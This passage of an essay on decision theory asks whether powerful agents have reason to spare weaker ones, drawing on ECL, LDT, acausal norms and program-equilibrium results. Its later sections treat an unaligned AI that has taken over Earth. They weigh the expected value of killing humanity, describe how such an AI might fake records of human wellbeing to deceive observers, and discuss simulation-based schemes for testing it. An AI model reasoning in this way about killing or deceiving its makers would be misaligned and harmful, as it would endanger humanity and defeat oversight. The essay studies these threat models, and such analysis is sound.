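The prior matters less when the stakes are very unequal. With the payoffs of the one-sided game and perfectly correlated choices, the threshold for *q* is about 99.9 percent, as it was for the purely Kantian player. The newcomers' ancestors were probably never that sure of being strong. But if the correlation is only 1 percent, the threshold falls to about 91 percent, and the choice of prior could easily matter again.

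### An agent that was never uncertain

Some agents might never have doubted their rank. For example, someone might build a machine that knows from the moment it first runs that nothing can resist it. Its *q* is 1, so under a policy of sparing it loses *c* and gains nothing. An updateless agent with this prior takes whatever it wants, as a CDT or EDT agent would.

A comment on Dai's post suggests a way around this for agents that somebody designed. Such an agent could do whatever its creator would have wanted if the creator could have written down the best response to every possible input. A creator who didn't know whether the agent would be stronger or weaker than its rivals might have wanted it to spare weaker ones, and the agent would then act on that uncertainty. But an agent built to pursue its own goals from its own prior has no reason to adopt its creator's point of view. The suggestion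 also doesn't apply to civilizations that evolved, because they have no creator.

The veil of ignorance would protect the weak from everyone, including Hobbes's man of irresistible power, because it requires an agent to choose as though it might have been weak, even if it never thought so. But a purely self-interested agent has no obvious reason to accept that requirement. Such an agent may still be wrong to think that nobody can do anything for it. Even if it is the strongest civilization within reach, there may be stronger ones elsewhere, and its choices may be linked to those of agents it will never meet.

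## Cooperation across a very large universe

Two agents that never meet can still help each other if each cares about what happens where the other lives. Neither can send the other anything, but each can act at home as the other would want. Oesterheld based his proposal for cooperation between distant civilizations on this idea. He called the proposal multiverse-wide superrationality, and it is now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

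In his example, you care only about reducing suffering, and there is almost none left where you live. You could reduce it a little further, which is worth 1 unit to you, or build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to distant agents who value such things. One of those agents may live in a world that already has plenty of art, but where people still suffer from wars and loneliness. She could relieve much of this suffering while giving up little of what she values. If she reasons as you do, your decision to build the society is evidence that she will help the people in her world, which would be worth far more to you than the 1 unit you gave up.

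### The argument in steps

ECL depends on the universe containing a great many reasoners. Oesterheld cites the physicist Max Tegmark, who in 2003 called a spatially infinite universe the simplest and most popular model in cosmology. A small universe could also contain enough civilizations if it expanded and collapsed repeatedly. Oesterheld adds that even someone who thinks there is only a 50 percent chance of a large universe should usually act as though it is large, because her choice would be linked to many more choices in a large universe. One exception is someone who wants to raise average welfare, because she has more influence in a small universe.

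The decisions of some of these reasoners must also be linked to yours. Few reasoners will be near-copies of you, but Oesterheld thinks weak links are enough. If your cooperation makes each of a billion agents 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, you can expect 10 million more to cooperate. He argues that with so many mostly independent decisions, some extra cooperation is almost certain, so this isn't a bet on a tiny chance of a huge prize. But if the 1 percentage point reflects a 1 percent chance that all billion agents think exactly as you do and a 99 percent chance that none do, you will probably get no extra cooperation.

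The agents linked to you must also have different goals from yours, or there would be nothing to trade. Oesterheld thinks many do, because a decision theory specifies how an agent pursues its goals, not which goals it has.

Both sides must also be able to gain. Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples, each with a hundred tons of steel in a separate universe. If the queen makes some of her steel into staples, she loses as much as the king gains, so they can't both gain by cooperating. He expects such cases to be rare, because most resources serve some goals better than others.

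Finally, the cooperators can't negotiate, so they need a compromise that each can work out alone. Oesterheld proposes that they all maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's utility. Treutlein shows that they must use the same weights to reach an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Suppose one cooperator could give up 1 unit of Alice's utility to create 3 of Bob's, while another could give up 2 units of Bob's to create 2 of Alice's. If both did so, Alice and Bob would each gain 1 unit. Cooperators who use different weights tend to miss such gains. Choosing the weights is a separate and difficult problem.

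Each cooperator can pursue this sum in its own region without knowing what the others are doing, as long as the value of the whole is the value of the regions added together. Some goals don't meet this condition. For example, someone who wants a proof of a certain theorem to exist somewhere gains nothing from a second proof, so cooperators who all tried to help her would mostly waste their effort.

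The compromise could require agents to treat their own goals as no more important than anyone else's. Suppose every agent can either gain 2 units for its own goals or give 1 unit to each of three randomly chosen cooperators. If their choices are perfectly correlated, an agent that gives can expect to receive 3 units, so every agent should give.

### What an agent must believe and value

Combining Oesterheld's conditions with the decision theory behind them, ECL gives an agent a reason to act differently only if the agent:

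- thinks there are probably many distant agents that reason as it does but have other goals
- accepts EDT, LDT or another theory that supports superrational cooperation
- cares about the state of the world, and not only about its own experiences or about following certain rules
- cares about what happens in places it can never reach
- can find out roughly what the other agents want
- can promote their goals cheaply enough for everyone to gain.

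An agent can care about distant places without being benevolent. For example, it might want as many paperclips as possible to exist, no matter where. But if it only wants to fill its own warehouse with paperclips, nobody in another galaxy can do anything for it.

This condition probably excludes the newcomers in the opening case, who want metals for their own civilization. If so, they could accept the rest of the argument and still have no reason to spare anyone. To have one, they would need a goal that distant agents could advance, such as having as many great buildings as possible across the universe. Most people seem to care only weakly about distant events. As Oesterheld notes, people in rich countries would usually save a child from drowning in a nearby pond, but they give fairly little to charities that help people far away.

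The agents being helped must care about distant places too. Oesterheld describes a species called the Namuhs, who understand ECL very well but care only about other Namuhs. Namuhs can't exist under our laws of physics, so nothing we do here could matter to them.

It is also hard to know what distant agents want. Oesterheld suggests inferring this from how biological and cultural evolution shape values. He points out that it is enough to promote goals that many cooperators probably share, without identifying any particular species. But our evidence of how evolution shapes values comes from only one planet.

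### Treutlein's model

Treutlein turned ECL into a formal game. Many players live in separate universes, each with a type, meaning its goals and the options open to it. Players know their own type but have only probabilities for everyone else's, which makes this a game of incomplete information. A player's expected utility is the utility it produces for itself plus what it can expect from all the others, and with enough players the first part hardly matters.

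Treutlein uses philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium to decide which choices are rational. In a dependency equilibrium, the players share a belief about how their choices are correlated, so each player treats their own choice as evidence about what the others will choose. Taking this into account, every option a player might take has at least as high an expected utility as any alternative. If the shared belief gives an option zero probability, the definition evaluates it using a sequence of beliefs that give every option some probability and converge to the shared belief. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, no player could do better by choosing differently while the others' choices stay fixed.

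Treutlein gives a small example with two equally common types. Each player's choice benefits itself and every other player as follows.

| Choice | Benefit to each player of the same type | Benefit to each player of the other type |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 2 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

Suppose everyone believes that all players will choose alike, which is the belief most favourable to cooperation. With one other player, I get 4 by cooperating, 2 from myself and 2 from the other player. If I defect, I get 3 from myself and have a 50 percent chance of another 3, which makes 4.5 on average, so I should defect. With ten other players, I get 2 + 10 × 2 = 22 by cooperating and can expect 3 + 10 × 1.5 = 18 by defecting, so I should cooperate. Cooperation is better whenever there are more than two other players, because the extra I can expect from them then exceeds what I give up myself.

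This shows that cooperation can be rational for players with suitable beliefs, but not that rational players will have those beliefs. Treutlein proves that every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, including the one in which everybody defects. If each player thinks the others will defect no matter what that player does, they should all defect. He also proves that any outcome at least as good for every type as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, so there are usually many to choose from.

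Treutlein assumes that all players share the same belief, an assumption he considers too restrictive. He also assumes a finite number of players, although he thinks a universe large enough for ECL is most likely infinite.

The gains also depend on how common each type thinks the other is. In one version of the model, utility is the square root of the resources spent on a goal, and two types follow an even-handed compromise. By Treutlein's formula, each type gains about 41 percent if it thinks half the other players are of the other type, but only about 5 percent if it thinks a quarter are. If utility instead grows with the logarithm of resources and resources are vast, the gain shrinks by a smaller proportion, from about 93 percent to 30 percent.

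### Agents who share your goals

In Treutlein's example, I cooperate even though other players of my type will also give something up. Finnveden examined how much this matters when choices are only partly correlated. His condition for a deal between two people was *r* × *s* × *m* × *n* > 1, where *r* and *s* are the correlations as each person sees them, and *m* and *n* are their leverage.

Now suppose that Alice wants only paperclips, and that where she lives a paperclip costs $6 and a staple $1. Bob wants only staples, and each item costs $6 where he lives. Alice can make six staples for every paperclip she gives up, so *m* is 6. Bob can make one paperclip for every staple he gives up, so *n* is 1. Each thinks that playing their part makes the other 10 percentage points more likely to play theirs. The product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, which is less than 1, so they can't make a deal.

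Finnveden then adds a huge number of paperclip makers in Alice's position and staple makers in Bob's. Alice thinks that if she cooperates, each of the other paperclip makers is 20 percentage points more likely to cooperate too, and Bob thinks the same about the other staple makers. Alice's own paperclips are now a negligible share of the total, so her main loss is the paperclips that the other makers become less likely to make. For each of these makers, she counts only 20 percent of the paperclips they would give up by cooperating, whereas in the two-person case she counted all the paperclips she gave up herself.

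Let *x* be the correlation among paperclip makers and *y* the correlation among staple makers. Suppose there are *A* paperclip makers, who each give up one paperclip, and *B* staple makers, who each give up *k* staples. Alice expects to gain if *Brnk* is more than *Ax*, and Bob expects to gain if *Asm* is more than *Byk*. Some value of *k* satisfies both conditions if

(*r* × *s*) / (*x* × *y*) × *m* × *n* > 1.

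With Finnveden's numbers, this is 0.01/0.04 × 6 = 1.5, so a deal is now possible. If the two groups are the same size, each staple maker should give up between two and three staples for every paperclip a paperclip maker gives up.

Two groups of agents can still make a deal when one outnumbers the other. If there were ten times as many paperclip makers as staple makers, each staple maker would have to give up between 20 and 30 staples instead, but a deal would still be possible if they could give up that many.

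The strength of the correlations also matters only in relative terms. If all four were a hundredth as strong, the result would still be 1.5, so the extreme weakness of our links with distant agents is no objection to ECL. But large numbers of agents can't make up for a link between groups that is much weaker than the links within them. Oesterheld's 10 million extra cooperators count for less if a similar number of agents who share your goals will give something up. In the paperclip case, the correlation between the groups has to be at least about 41 percent as strong as the correlation within them.

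Finnveden expects the fraction in his condition to be below 1, because agents are probably more closely linked to those who resemble them. If so, the queen and king cannot make a deal, however many of them there are, since their leverages multiply to exactly 1. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, suspects that agents are much more correlated with those who share their values, which would rule out many other deals too.

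Finnveden's calculation also requires everyone in a group to be in the same situation, to know the figures, and to know that the others know them. He is optimistic that cooperation would survive some variation and uncertainty, but says fair deals would be harder to find.

### Helping those who can do nothing for you

Large numbers don't help a group that has no leverage. As on the donation ladder, such a group can benefit only if someone else is involved.

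Oesterheld illustrates this with a man called Luca, who cares mainly about conscious experience and believes that ordinary computation can't produce it. He also believes that there are many universes that a computer could simulate perfectly, and that their inhabitants are intelligent but not conscious. They can still have goals and reason about whether to cooperate with distant agents. Luca has worked out what some of them want, and he could promote their goals in his own universe while giving up very little. They may care about what happens in his universe, but they can do nothing for him because he doesn't care about what happens in theirs.

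Oesterheld thinks that Luca should help them anyway, because this makes agents elsewhere more likely to promote his goals, including perhaps some he could never help himself. Suppose helping sets Luca's goals back by 1 unit, and his helping makes others like him 20 percentage points more likely to help too. Suppose it also makes an equal number of potential benefactors 10 percentage points more likely to promote his goals. Helping is then worthwhile if each benefactor can give him more than 2 units. The calculation doesn't depend on what the unconscious agents could do for him.

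Luca's benefactors also need a reason to help him. On the donation ladder, the player at the top had no reason to help unless she was updateless. But a large universe may have no top, because who can help whom depends on what each agent cares about as well as on its strength. The unconscious agents might be able to help Luca's benefactors, who might be able to help Luca. Luca's case for helping the unconscious agents also assumes that he couldn't get the same benefits by following a rule that leaves them out, which is far from obvious.

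### What this means for a weak neighbour

If the newcomers do care about distant places and accept the rest of the argument, Luca's case shows that the weaker civilization's inability to repay them doesn't necessarily rule out cooperation. But although the unconscious agents can't help Luca, they can still act in their own universes and may be useful to others, whereas the weaker civilization may be unable to do much for anyone.

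ECL also gives the newcomers a reason to promote certain goals, but not a general reason to respect whoever they meet. It favours sparing the weaker civilization if that civilization's own goals count in the compromise, which they may not if its people have never reasoned about cooperating in this way. Otherwise, ECL favours sparing it only if agents elsewhere, whose goals do count, care what happens to such civilizations.

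Even if some of the cooperators want the weaker civilization to survive, other goals may outweigh theirs. Suppose digging up its cities is worth 10 units to the newcomers' goals, which have a weight of 0.2 in the compromise, and sparing the civilization is worth 8 units to goals that favour its survival. If those goals have a weight of 0.3, sparing it adds 2.4 to the weighted sum and digging adds 2, so the newcomers should spare it. If their weight is 0.2, sparing it adds only 1.6, so the newcomers should dig.

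Distant cooperators might also want things that the newcomers could make from the metals. Even newcomers who don't need the metals could then have a reason to mine the weaker civilization's land on behalf of agents they will never meet.

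## Sparing the weak because someone stronger may respond

Distant cooperators never find out how the newcomers treated their weaker neighbour, but a stronger civilization that arrived in person might, and it could then treat the newcomers the same way. The newcomers might also be in a simulation, with someone stronger already watching them. Either possibility could give a selfish agent a reason to spare the weak. The first depends on a norm among powerful agents, and the second depends on a reward from whoever runs the simulation.

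### A rule among powers

Almost any agent could one day meet a stronger one. If it wants to be spared, it has some reason to support a rule that the strong spare the weak. You can think of the agents that keep this rule as an alliance. Members usually give up little by sparing weak agents, because weak agents don't take up much room, and in return they can hope for mercy from every stronger member.

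On the donation ladder, a player's only reason to give was that other players' choices were linked to hers. In an alliance, stronger members can also check how a member has treated others. They spare those who spared others, and perhaps rob the rest. This could give even an agent that follows CDT a reason to spare the weak, since doing so would cause stronger members to treat it better later.

Civilizations that can't contact each other might arrive at such a rule too. If two of them tried to make a deal by simulating each other, each simulation would have to contain the other's simulation, and so on forever. They can avoid this by reasoning about each other in general terms. According to the idea of acausal normalcy, they would also do better to work out which norms most civilizations would accept than to bargain with each one separately, and many of those norms would look like ordinary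 human morality.

A result in logic called Payor's lemma shows how this reasoning can come to an end. Let *x* be "all of us keep the rule", and let □ mean "we can prove that". Suppose all the civilizations will keep the rule if they can prove that a proof of *x* would make *x* true. In symbols, □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. This looks hopelessly circular, but *x* follows in a few steps:

1. If *x* is true, then "□*x* → *x*" is true as well, because its conclusion is true.
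2. So a proof of *x* would give us a proof of "□*x* → *x*". That is, □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*).
3. Combining this with the supposition gives □*x* → *x*.
4. We have now proved □*x* → *x*, so □(□*x* → *x*) is true.
5. By the supposition again, *x* is true.

Everyone keeps the rule without having to simulate anyone else. But the proof doesn't depend on what the rule is. If the civilizations had been ready to adopt "take whatever the helpless own" on the same terms, the lemma would show that they all follow that rule. The proof also assumes that the civilizations are willing to act on such proofs and know enough about each other to construct them.

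A more promising reason to expect a merciful rule is that every agent has boundaries. A cell has a membrane, a person has skin and a country has a border, and an agent that could keep nothing out wouldn't stay separate for long. Civilizations that reflect on norms may therefore tend to favour asking for consent before crossing a boundary. Under that norm, the newcomers would need their neighbour's permission to land or dig. It seems plausible that most civilizations want others to respect their own boundaries, but it is less obvious that they would respect the boundaries of those who can't defend them.

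The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests there may be a "cosmic host", meaning one or more beings whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. Its members could be advanced civilizations, artificial minds, the operators of a simulation or a god. If such a host exists, newcomers would be wise to follow its norms. But they would have very little evidence of what those norms are, and the norms may mainly suit the host's most powerful members.

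### Keeping one's makers alive

The same argument might apply to an AI that had taken control of Earth and cared nothing about the people who built it. It might expect to meet others as it spread through space. In the economist Robin Hanson's model of "grabby aliens", some civilizations expand so fast that the light from their territory arrives only shortly before they do, so an empty sky would be weak evidence that nobody is coming. The AI wouldn't know how strong the others were or what they valued. Some might be AIs that still served their own makers and disapproved of an AI that had killed its makers.

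Suppose the AI loses 1 unit by leaving humans alone, and there is a 1 percent chance that it will one day meet a stronger power that would punish it for killing them. If it would lose 1,000 units from the punishment, the expected loss from killing them is 10 units, so it should leave them alone. Killing them is also irreversible, whereas an AI that spares them can still kill them later.

Whether this argument gives an AI reason to spare humans depends on its decision theory. Under CDT, it does so only if the AI expects someone to find out and respond. Under LDT, the AI could also consider that other AIs with the same reasoning are deciding whether to spare their own makers, and it may prefer to live among AIs that do. Under EDT, sparing humans might be evidence that the AIs it meets will be merciful, but killing them might be evidence that it is the ruthless kind of agent that survives.

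An AI that left humans alone might also lose much more than the land they live on, if they could build a second AI or side with a rival when one arrived.

### What observers can check

An AI that controls a galaxy and leaves humans one planet gives observers very little evidence of its generosity, just as a billionaire does by giving $100 to charity. To send a convincing signal, the AI would have to give humans much more, and sparing them would no longer be a small sacrifice.

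The AI could also cheat. It might kill everyone and fake records of their happiness, or keep a few miserable people and make them smile for visitors. In the example above, suppose observers would detect the deception only 5 percent of the time. Cheating would then have an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 0.5, plus whatever the AI gives up to fake the evidence. If it gives up less than 0.5, cheating is better for it than sparing people. Observers who understand this will ignore the evidence, so even an honest AI gains nothing by providing it.

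Two AIs might instead inspect each other's code to see whether they could trust each other. If this worked, neither would need to know how the other had treated its makers. But it is dangerous for an AI to show its code to a stranger whose strength it doesn't know.

Another problem is that the strongest observers have the least use for the information. A civilization that robs everyone weaker threatens its equals, so they would want to know about its past, but a far stronger civilization has nothing to fear from it and needs some other reason to punish it. Ordinary self-interest therefore makes the alliance work best among near-equals, roughly as Hobbes and Hume would have expected.

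### An agent that knows it is supreme

An agent that is certain no one is stronger gains nothing from the alliance. If the others know this, agents could abandon the rule one after another, starting with the strongest, just as they stopped giving on the donation ladder.

An agent could probably never be certain that it has no superior, because it would need to know why the sky looks empty and what lies beyond the farthest region it can observe. But it doesn't need certainty, because in the example, killing the humans becomes worthwhile once the chance of punishment falls below one in a thousand. An AI that explored for a billion years without meeting anyone might well become that confident.

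### Ten planets for one

An agent may never rule out that it is in a simulation, however far it explores. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposed a way to use this. Suppose humanity builds a superintelligent AI that shares humanity's goals, and then spreads across much of the universe. Humanity could spend a small part of its wealth on simulating societies that are about to build a superintelligent AI that doesn't share their goals. In each simulation, the AI takes over when it is clever enough to defeat the simulated humans but not yet clever enough to tell that its world is a simulation.

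The simulators watch what the AI does next. To pass, it must stop anyone from building a rival AI but otherwise leave people alone, and it must rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes intelligent enough to investigate whether its world is real. If it passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets to use as it likes, as long as it doesn't torture anyone. An AI that fails can expect a computer to run on at most.

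Now suppose an AI really does take over Earth. It wants as many paperclips as possible, so ten planets are worth ten times as much to it as one. Let *p* be the probability that it is in one of these simulations. If it spares humanity, it gains ten planets in a simulation and loses one outside it. It should therefore spare humanity if 10*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, if *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 percent.

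The value of *p* depends on how many civilizations survive and how many simulations they run. In one of Matolcsi's examples, half survive and each survivor runs two simulations. That gives two simulated takeovers for every real one, so *p* is 2/3. If only 1 percent survived, each would have to run about ten simulations to get *p* above 1/11.

As the AI spreads through space, it will become more confident that its world is real, because simulating so much would take a great deal of computation. But by then it will already have bound itself not to harm anyone, so it can't go back on the deal even if it discovers that it is supreme.

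This argument requires less of the strong agent than the argument for cooperating with distant agents does. A CDT agent can accept it, since restraint would cause the simulators to reward the agent. The agent also needn't care what happens in places it can never reach, because the simulators reward it directly. The newcomers, for example, want metals for their own civilization, and ten planets' worth would suit them well.

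Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson on SL4, an early online forum about superintelligence, and notes that the book *Superintelligence* discusses it briefly as "anthropic capture".

A more extreme variant, called a karma test, targets agents that think they have no superior. The simulators edit an agent's thoughts so that it makes systematic mistakes about mathematics and logic without noticing. It concludes that it rules its universe, and that no one could challenge it unless logic were different. The simulators then give it more resources in the real world if it treats weaker agents kindly than if it treats them harshly. An agent that knows about such tests can't fully trust even a proof that it is supreme, but if it doubts its own logic that much, it also has little reason to trust the argument for mercy.

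Matolcsi suggests something similar on a smaller scale. The simulators could make a simulated AI believe that humans almost never succeed in building safe AI. A real AI that reached this conclusion then couldn't rely on it. He has doubts about the ethics of tampering with an AI's mind this way.

### Does the number of simulations matter?

The title of the post suggests a trick, but Matolcsi says there isn't one, because people in luckier worlds really do pay to save people in unluckier ones. Let *s* be the share of civilizations that survive, and let *k* be the number of simulations each survivor runs. The condition for sparing humanity is then

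10*sk* > 1 − *s*.

The left side is the average number of planets the survivors hand over per civilization. The right side is the number of planets the real AIs give up. An AI that simply wants more planets cares only about these totals, so it values a million transfers of ten planets the same as one transfer of ten million.

In the comments, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, argued that the simulations are therefore unnecessary. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly said that the survivors only need to predict accurately what the AI will do. Matolcsi largely agreed, but he still wanted many simulations, in case the first AI to take over was less sophisticated and would be swayed only by thinking it was probably in a simulation.

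Soares also objected that for some AIs the offer would be a threat. An AI that cares about its own experiences, including those of its simulated copies, might have been better off if nobody had created the copies to test. Soares thought a sensible agent would ignore such threats. Matolcsi replied that he was careful to make every simulated AI better off for having existed, including those that failed the test.

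### Was survival ever likely enough?

Soares doubted that the survivors would have enough to offer. His argument uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance events split the world into branches of different weights. You can think humanity has a 20 percent chance of surviving without expecting it to survive in 20 percent of the branches that start from today. For example, if you don't know whether a bridge can carry a truck, you might give the truck a 20 percent chance of getting across, but it will probably cross in nearly every branch or in almost none.

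If humanity is doomed, survival might take extraordinary luck. Soares imagined a world that needed 75 coincidences, each with even odds, to succeed. The branches in which humanity survived would have a weight of one in 2<sup>75</sup>, or about one in 40 billion trillion. He estimated that even if the survivors gave up everything they had, they would struggle to secure a single star for humanity in the branches that failed.

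Matolcsi answered that the survivors don't have to share our present situation. They could have split off from our history 200 years ago, or be similar enough to us to have had the same idea. He also thought Soares's figure was hard to reconcile with Soares's career, because if coincidences make so little difference, it also makes little difference that someone like Soares happened to be born and work on AI safety, and perhaps he should be buying malaria nets instead.

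Greenblatt gave a numerical example. Soares presumably thinks the chance of disaster would be at least one in ten billion higher without him, and very little quantum luck determined whether he was born. A few lucky events could therefore raise the chance of survival by far more than one in 2<sup>75</sup>.

Soares replied that he had meant the figure as the price of a star, not as an estimate of our chances. He agreed that 75 coincidences would very likely be enough if they started 50 years ago, but he wasn't sure they would be if they started today. He added that people who split off from us recently would care most about us, but if we are doomed, hardly any of them survive. Those who split off long ago include more survivors, but they have many other lost worlds to save and less reason to choose ours.

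### Guessing what the AI wants

The survivors also have to offer the AI something it wants. Soares pointed out that not every AI wants paperclips. One might want giant gold obelisks, and people in another branch would struggle to work out what had killed us.

Matolcsi answered that the simulators don't need to know what the real AI wants. The AI only has to be unable to tell whether it is in a simulation. He imagined two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants corkscrews. One is simulated and the other is real, but neither knows which it is. If each learns that the simulated one will get ten planets for giving up one, both should give up a planet, even though the simulators never copied the real AI or learned what it wanted.

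Soares then argued that most of the AIs the simulators invented would never exist in reality, so a real AI might be confident that it was real. He compared this to a gas that was once squeezed into a corner of a box. It is easy to invent a plausible arrangement of its particles today, but very hard to invent one that could really have come from that corner. Matolcsi replied that a young AI knows no better than the simulators which worlds could really have come about, so the details of its own world don't tell it whether that world is real or simulated.

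While the two of them were drawing up a bet, Soares conceded that this part of his argument was wrong. One reason was that the simulators could hide near a planet where life had evolved, wait until its inhabitants were about to launch a dangerous AI, and test that AI, without having to invent anything.

But Soares thought this example also showed that the disguise was unnecessary. The simulators could introduce themselves to the AI and offer it a star in exchange for its makers. An AI that expected such buyers would keep copies of its makers to sell. Soares called this "sale to local aliens" and expected the results to be strange rather than pleasant. Some buyers might give people a good life, but others would want them for different purposes.

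### Would anyone pay?

Giving up ten planets to save one is a bad trade for anyone who only wants as many happy planets as possible. Soares guessed that the survivors would find better uses for their wealth. Matolcsi replied that many people also care about their friends and children, not just the number of happy planets, and that a few such people could give up the ten planets themselves.

An AI that spares people might lose more than a single planet, because having to work around them could delay its expansion. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach. Allowing for rival civilizations, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million per year, and thinks the survivors could give back several times that much. Another commenter thought the AI would lose much more by leaving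 people alive early on, because they might build a second AI.

The survivors also have to keep their word. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, thought people should promise only to consider the plan carefully later, since bargains of this kind could be dangerous in ways nobody yet understands. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, doubted that anyone could make a binding promise. He gave the example of a child who vows to spend all his future wealth on comic books, a vow the adult will ignore. Matolcsi said an adult might well honour a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on toys. Dai replied that even such a small share would matter more to people who always had a good use for more resources.

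Matolcsi later weakened his promise, saying he would support the plan if he lived to see such a future and nobody had found a serious new objection. An AI that thinks the survivors have only a 50% chance of keeping the promise should value the offer at five planets instead of ten. The threshold for *p* then rises from 1/11 to 1/6, but the plan can still work.

Greenblatt argued that the survivors could have a selfish reason to help if many civilizations insured each other. For example, three planets might each have an independent 50 percent chance of losing control to an AI, and agree that any survivor will spend up to a thousandth of its resources on saving the others. If the insurance works, each species' chance of dying falls from 50 percent to 12.5 percent, because it dies only if all three planets lose control.

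Soares replied that a competent civilization could find out that it was competent and refuse to join the insurance pool, just as people wouldn't want to share health insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. Greenblatt answered that everyone would have wanted to sign up at the age of ten, before anyone had smoked, and that an updateless agent would honour that agreement. Soares thought this was like asking someone to sign a contract on condition that they didn't read the fine print. He also expected disasters to be correlated, so the pool would often have no survivors to cover the others. Greenblatt thought that kindness from the survivors was more likely to save anyone than insurance.

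### Why simulators would reward mercy

If the survivors reward mercy out of kindness, the strong agent's reason to be merciful depends on their goodwill. An AI that had won its own world could also run simulations, and reward AIs that took everything. Suppose an AI has a 20 percent chance of being in a simulation that rewards mercy and a chance *r* of being in one that rewards ruthlessness, and the reward in either is ten planets. If it is in neither, sparing humanity means giving up one planet. On average, sparing humanity then gains the AI 2 planets and loses it 10*r* + (0.8 − *r*). The AI should spare humanity if *r* is 10 percent, because the loss is 1.7 planets, but not if *r* is 15 percent, because the loss is 2.15.

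Matolcsi doubts that the ruthless simulators would offer so much. An AI that values all planets equally won't give up ten planets to gain one, whereas people who especially want to save Earth will. This is a good reason to expect more offers on behalf of Earth than against it, but other simulators could care just as strongly about something else.

One commenter pointed out that people could apply the argument to themselves. In some other history, crows may have evolved into the dominant species, and their descendants may now be running simulations to see how humans treat crows. The commenter asked whether we should therefore be kinder to crows. Matolcsi agreed that this was a small extra reason to treat animals well, but he thought it was much weaker than the AI's reason to spare people, because no crow ever feared losing to the primates and resolved to reward merciful ones.

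Unlike the crows, the neighbour's people can understand the danger and resolve that, if they ever become powerful, they will simulate encounters like this one and reward those who show restraint. The newcomers have a selfish reason to hold back if they think that people like these sometimes do become powerful and keep such resolutions.

Hobbes would have recognized this reason for sparing the weak. The newcomers hold back because someone stronger may reward or punish them, much as a thief leaves a shop alone when he thinks a policeman may be inside. Besides reasoning well, they need to believe that someone stronger is likely enough to exist and prefers mercy. If they thought it wanted monuments instead, the same reasoning would lead them to build monuments, even on their neighbour's farmland.

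## The objection that those with nothing to offer receive nothing

Some of the main developers of logical decision theory (LDT) think it gives the weak almost no protection. Soares complains that people who hear about LDT tend to imagine its followers as friendly. In his view, an LDT agent cooperates with its copy only because it gets more of what it wants that way. If it wants paperclips and can get more by taking a weaker party's land, it takes the land. Soares was writing about AI and humanity, but his argument applies equally to the newcomers.

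### Boxes that are already full

Soares starts from Newcomb's problem. In the standard version, the large box is closed, so you choose without seeing whether the predictor has put $1 million in it. An LDT agent takes only that box and usually gets the million, while a CDT agent takes both boxes and usually gets only the $1,000 in the small one.

Suppose that a being called Omicron puts $1 million in one box and $1,000 in the other, whatever you are going to do. You may take either box or both. The LDT agent takes both and leaves with $1,001,000, because its choice doesn't affect what is in the boxes. It gave up $1,000 in Newcomb's problem only because the contents of the closed box depended on its choice.

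A weak dependence can be enough. With these amounts, you should leave the $1,000 if the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time, the same threshold as in Lewis's game. But the dependence has to be of the right kind. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both happen to be pink. Their answers to the same sum depend on the same arithmetic, but their colours match only by coincidence. If the Paris shop had stocked a green one instead, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

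Let *d* be how much more likely the other party is to help me if my reasoning tells me to spare it than if my reasoning tells me to rob it. If its help is worth *b* to me and sparing it costs me *c*, I should spare it when

*d* × *b* > *c*.

This looks just like Oesterheld's condition for cooperation, except that an LDT agent ignores coincidences when it calculates *d*. In the one-sided game, the weak agent cannot help, so *b* is zero. Omicron gives a great deal, but *d* is zero. The product of *b* and *d* is zero in both cases, so the agent takes everything.

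### Defecting against a rock

Soares also imagines a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the other player is a rock with "cooperate" written on it. With Lewis's payoffs, an LDT agent gets $1,000,000 if it cooperates and $1,001,000 if it defects, so it defects.

Unlike the weak agent in the one-sided game, the rock provides a lot, but it does so unconditionally. A weak party can therefore be very useful to a strong one and still get nothing back. Suppose the newcomers' neighbours are hospitable and show every visitor where to find the richest ore. The newcomers gain, but they would gain just as much if they were planning to rob their neighbours.

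Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied this problem using programs that can read each other's code before they play. CooperateBot always cooperates, like the rock, and DefectBot always defects. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because Löb's theorem, a result in logic closely related to Payor's lemma, guarantees that each finds the proof it is looking for.

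FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues considered this a waste, so they designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, so PrudentBot defects against it.

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | Both cooperate | Both defect | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
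| **PrudentBot** | Only CooperateBot cooperates | Both defect | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |

The extra test is important because the rock passes a simpler one. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) discusses a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. CooperateBot cooperates whatever anyone does, so it cooperates if you do and passes this test, even though the test sounds like what Soares requires. To exclude CooperateBot, you also have to ask whether it would ever refuse to cooperate.

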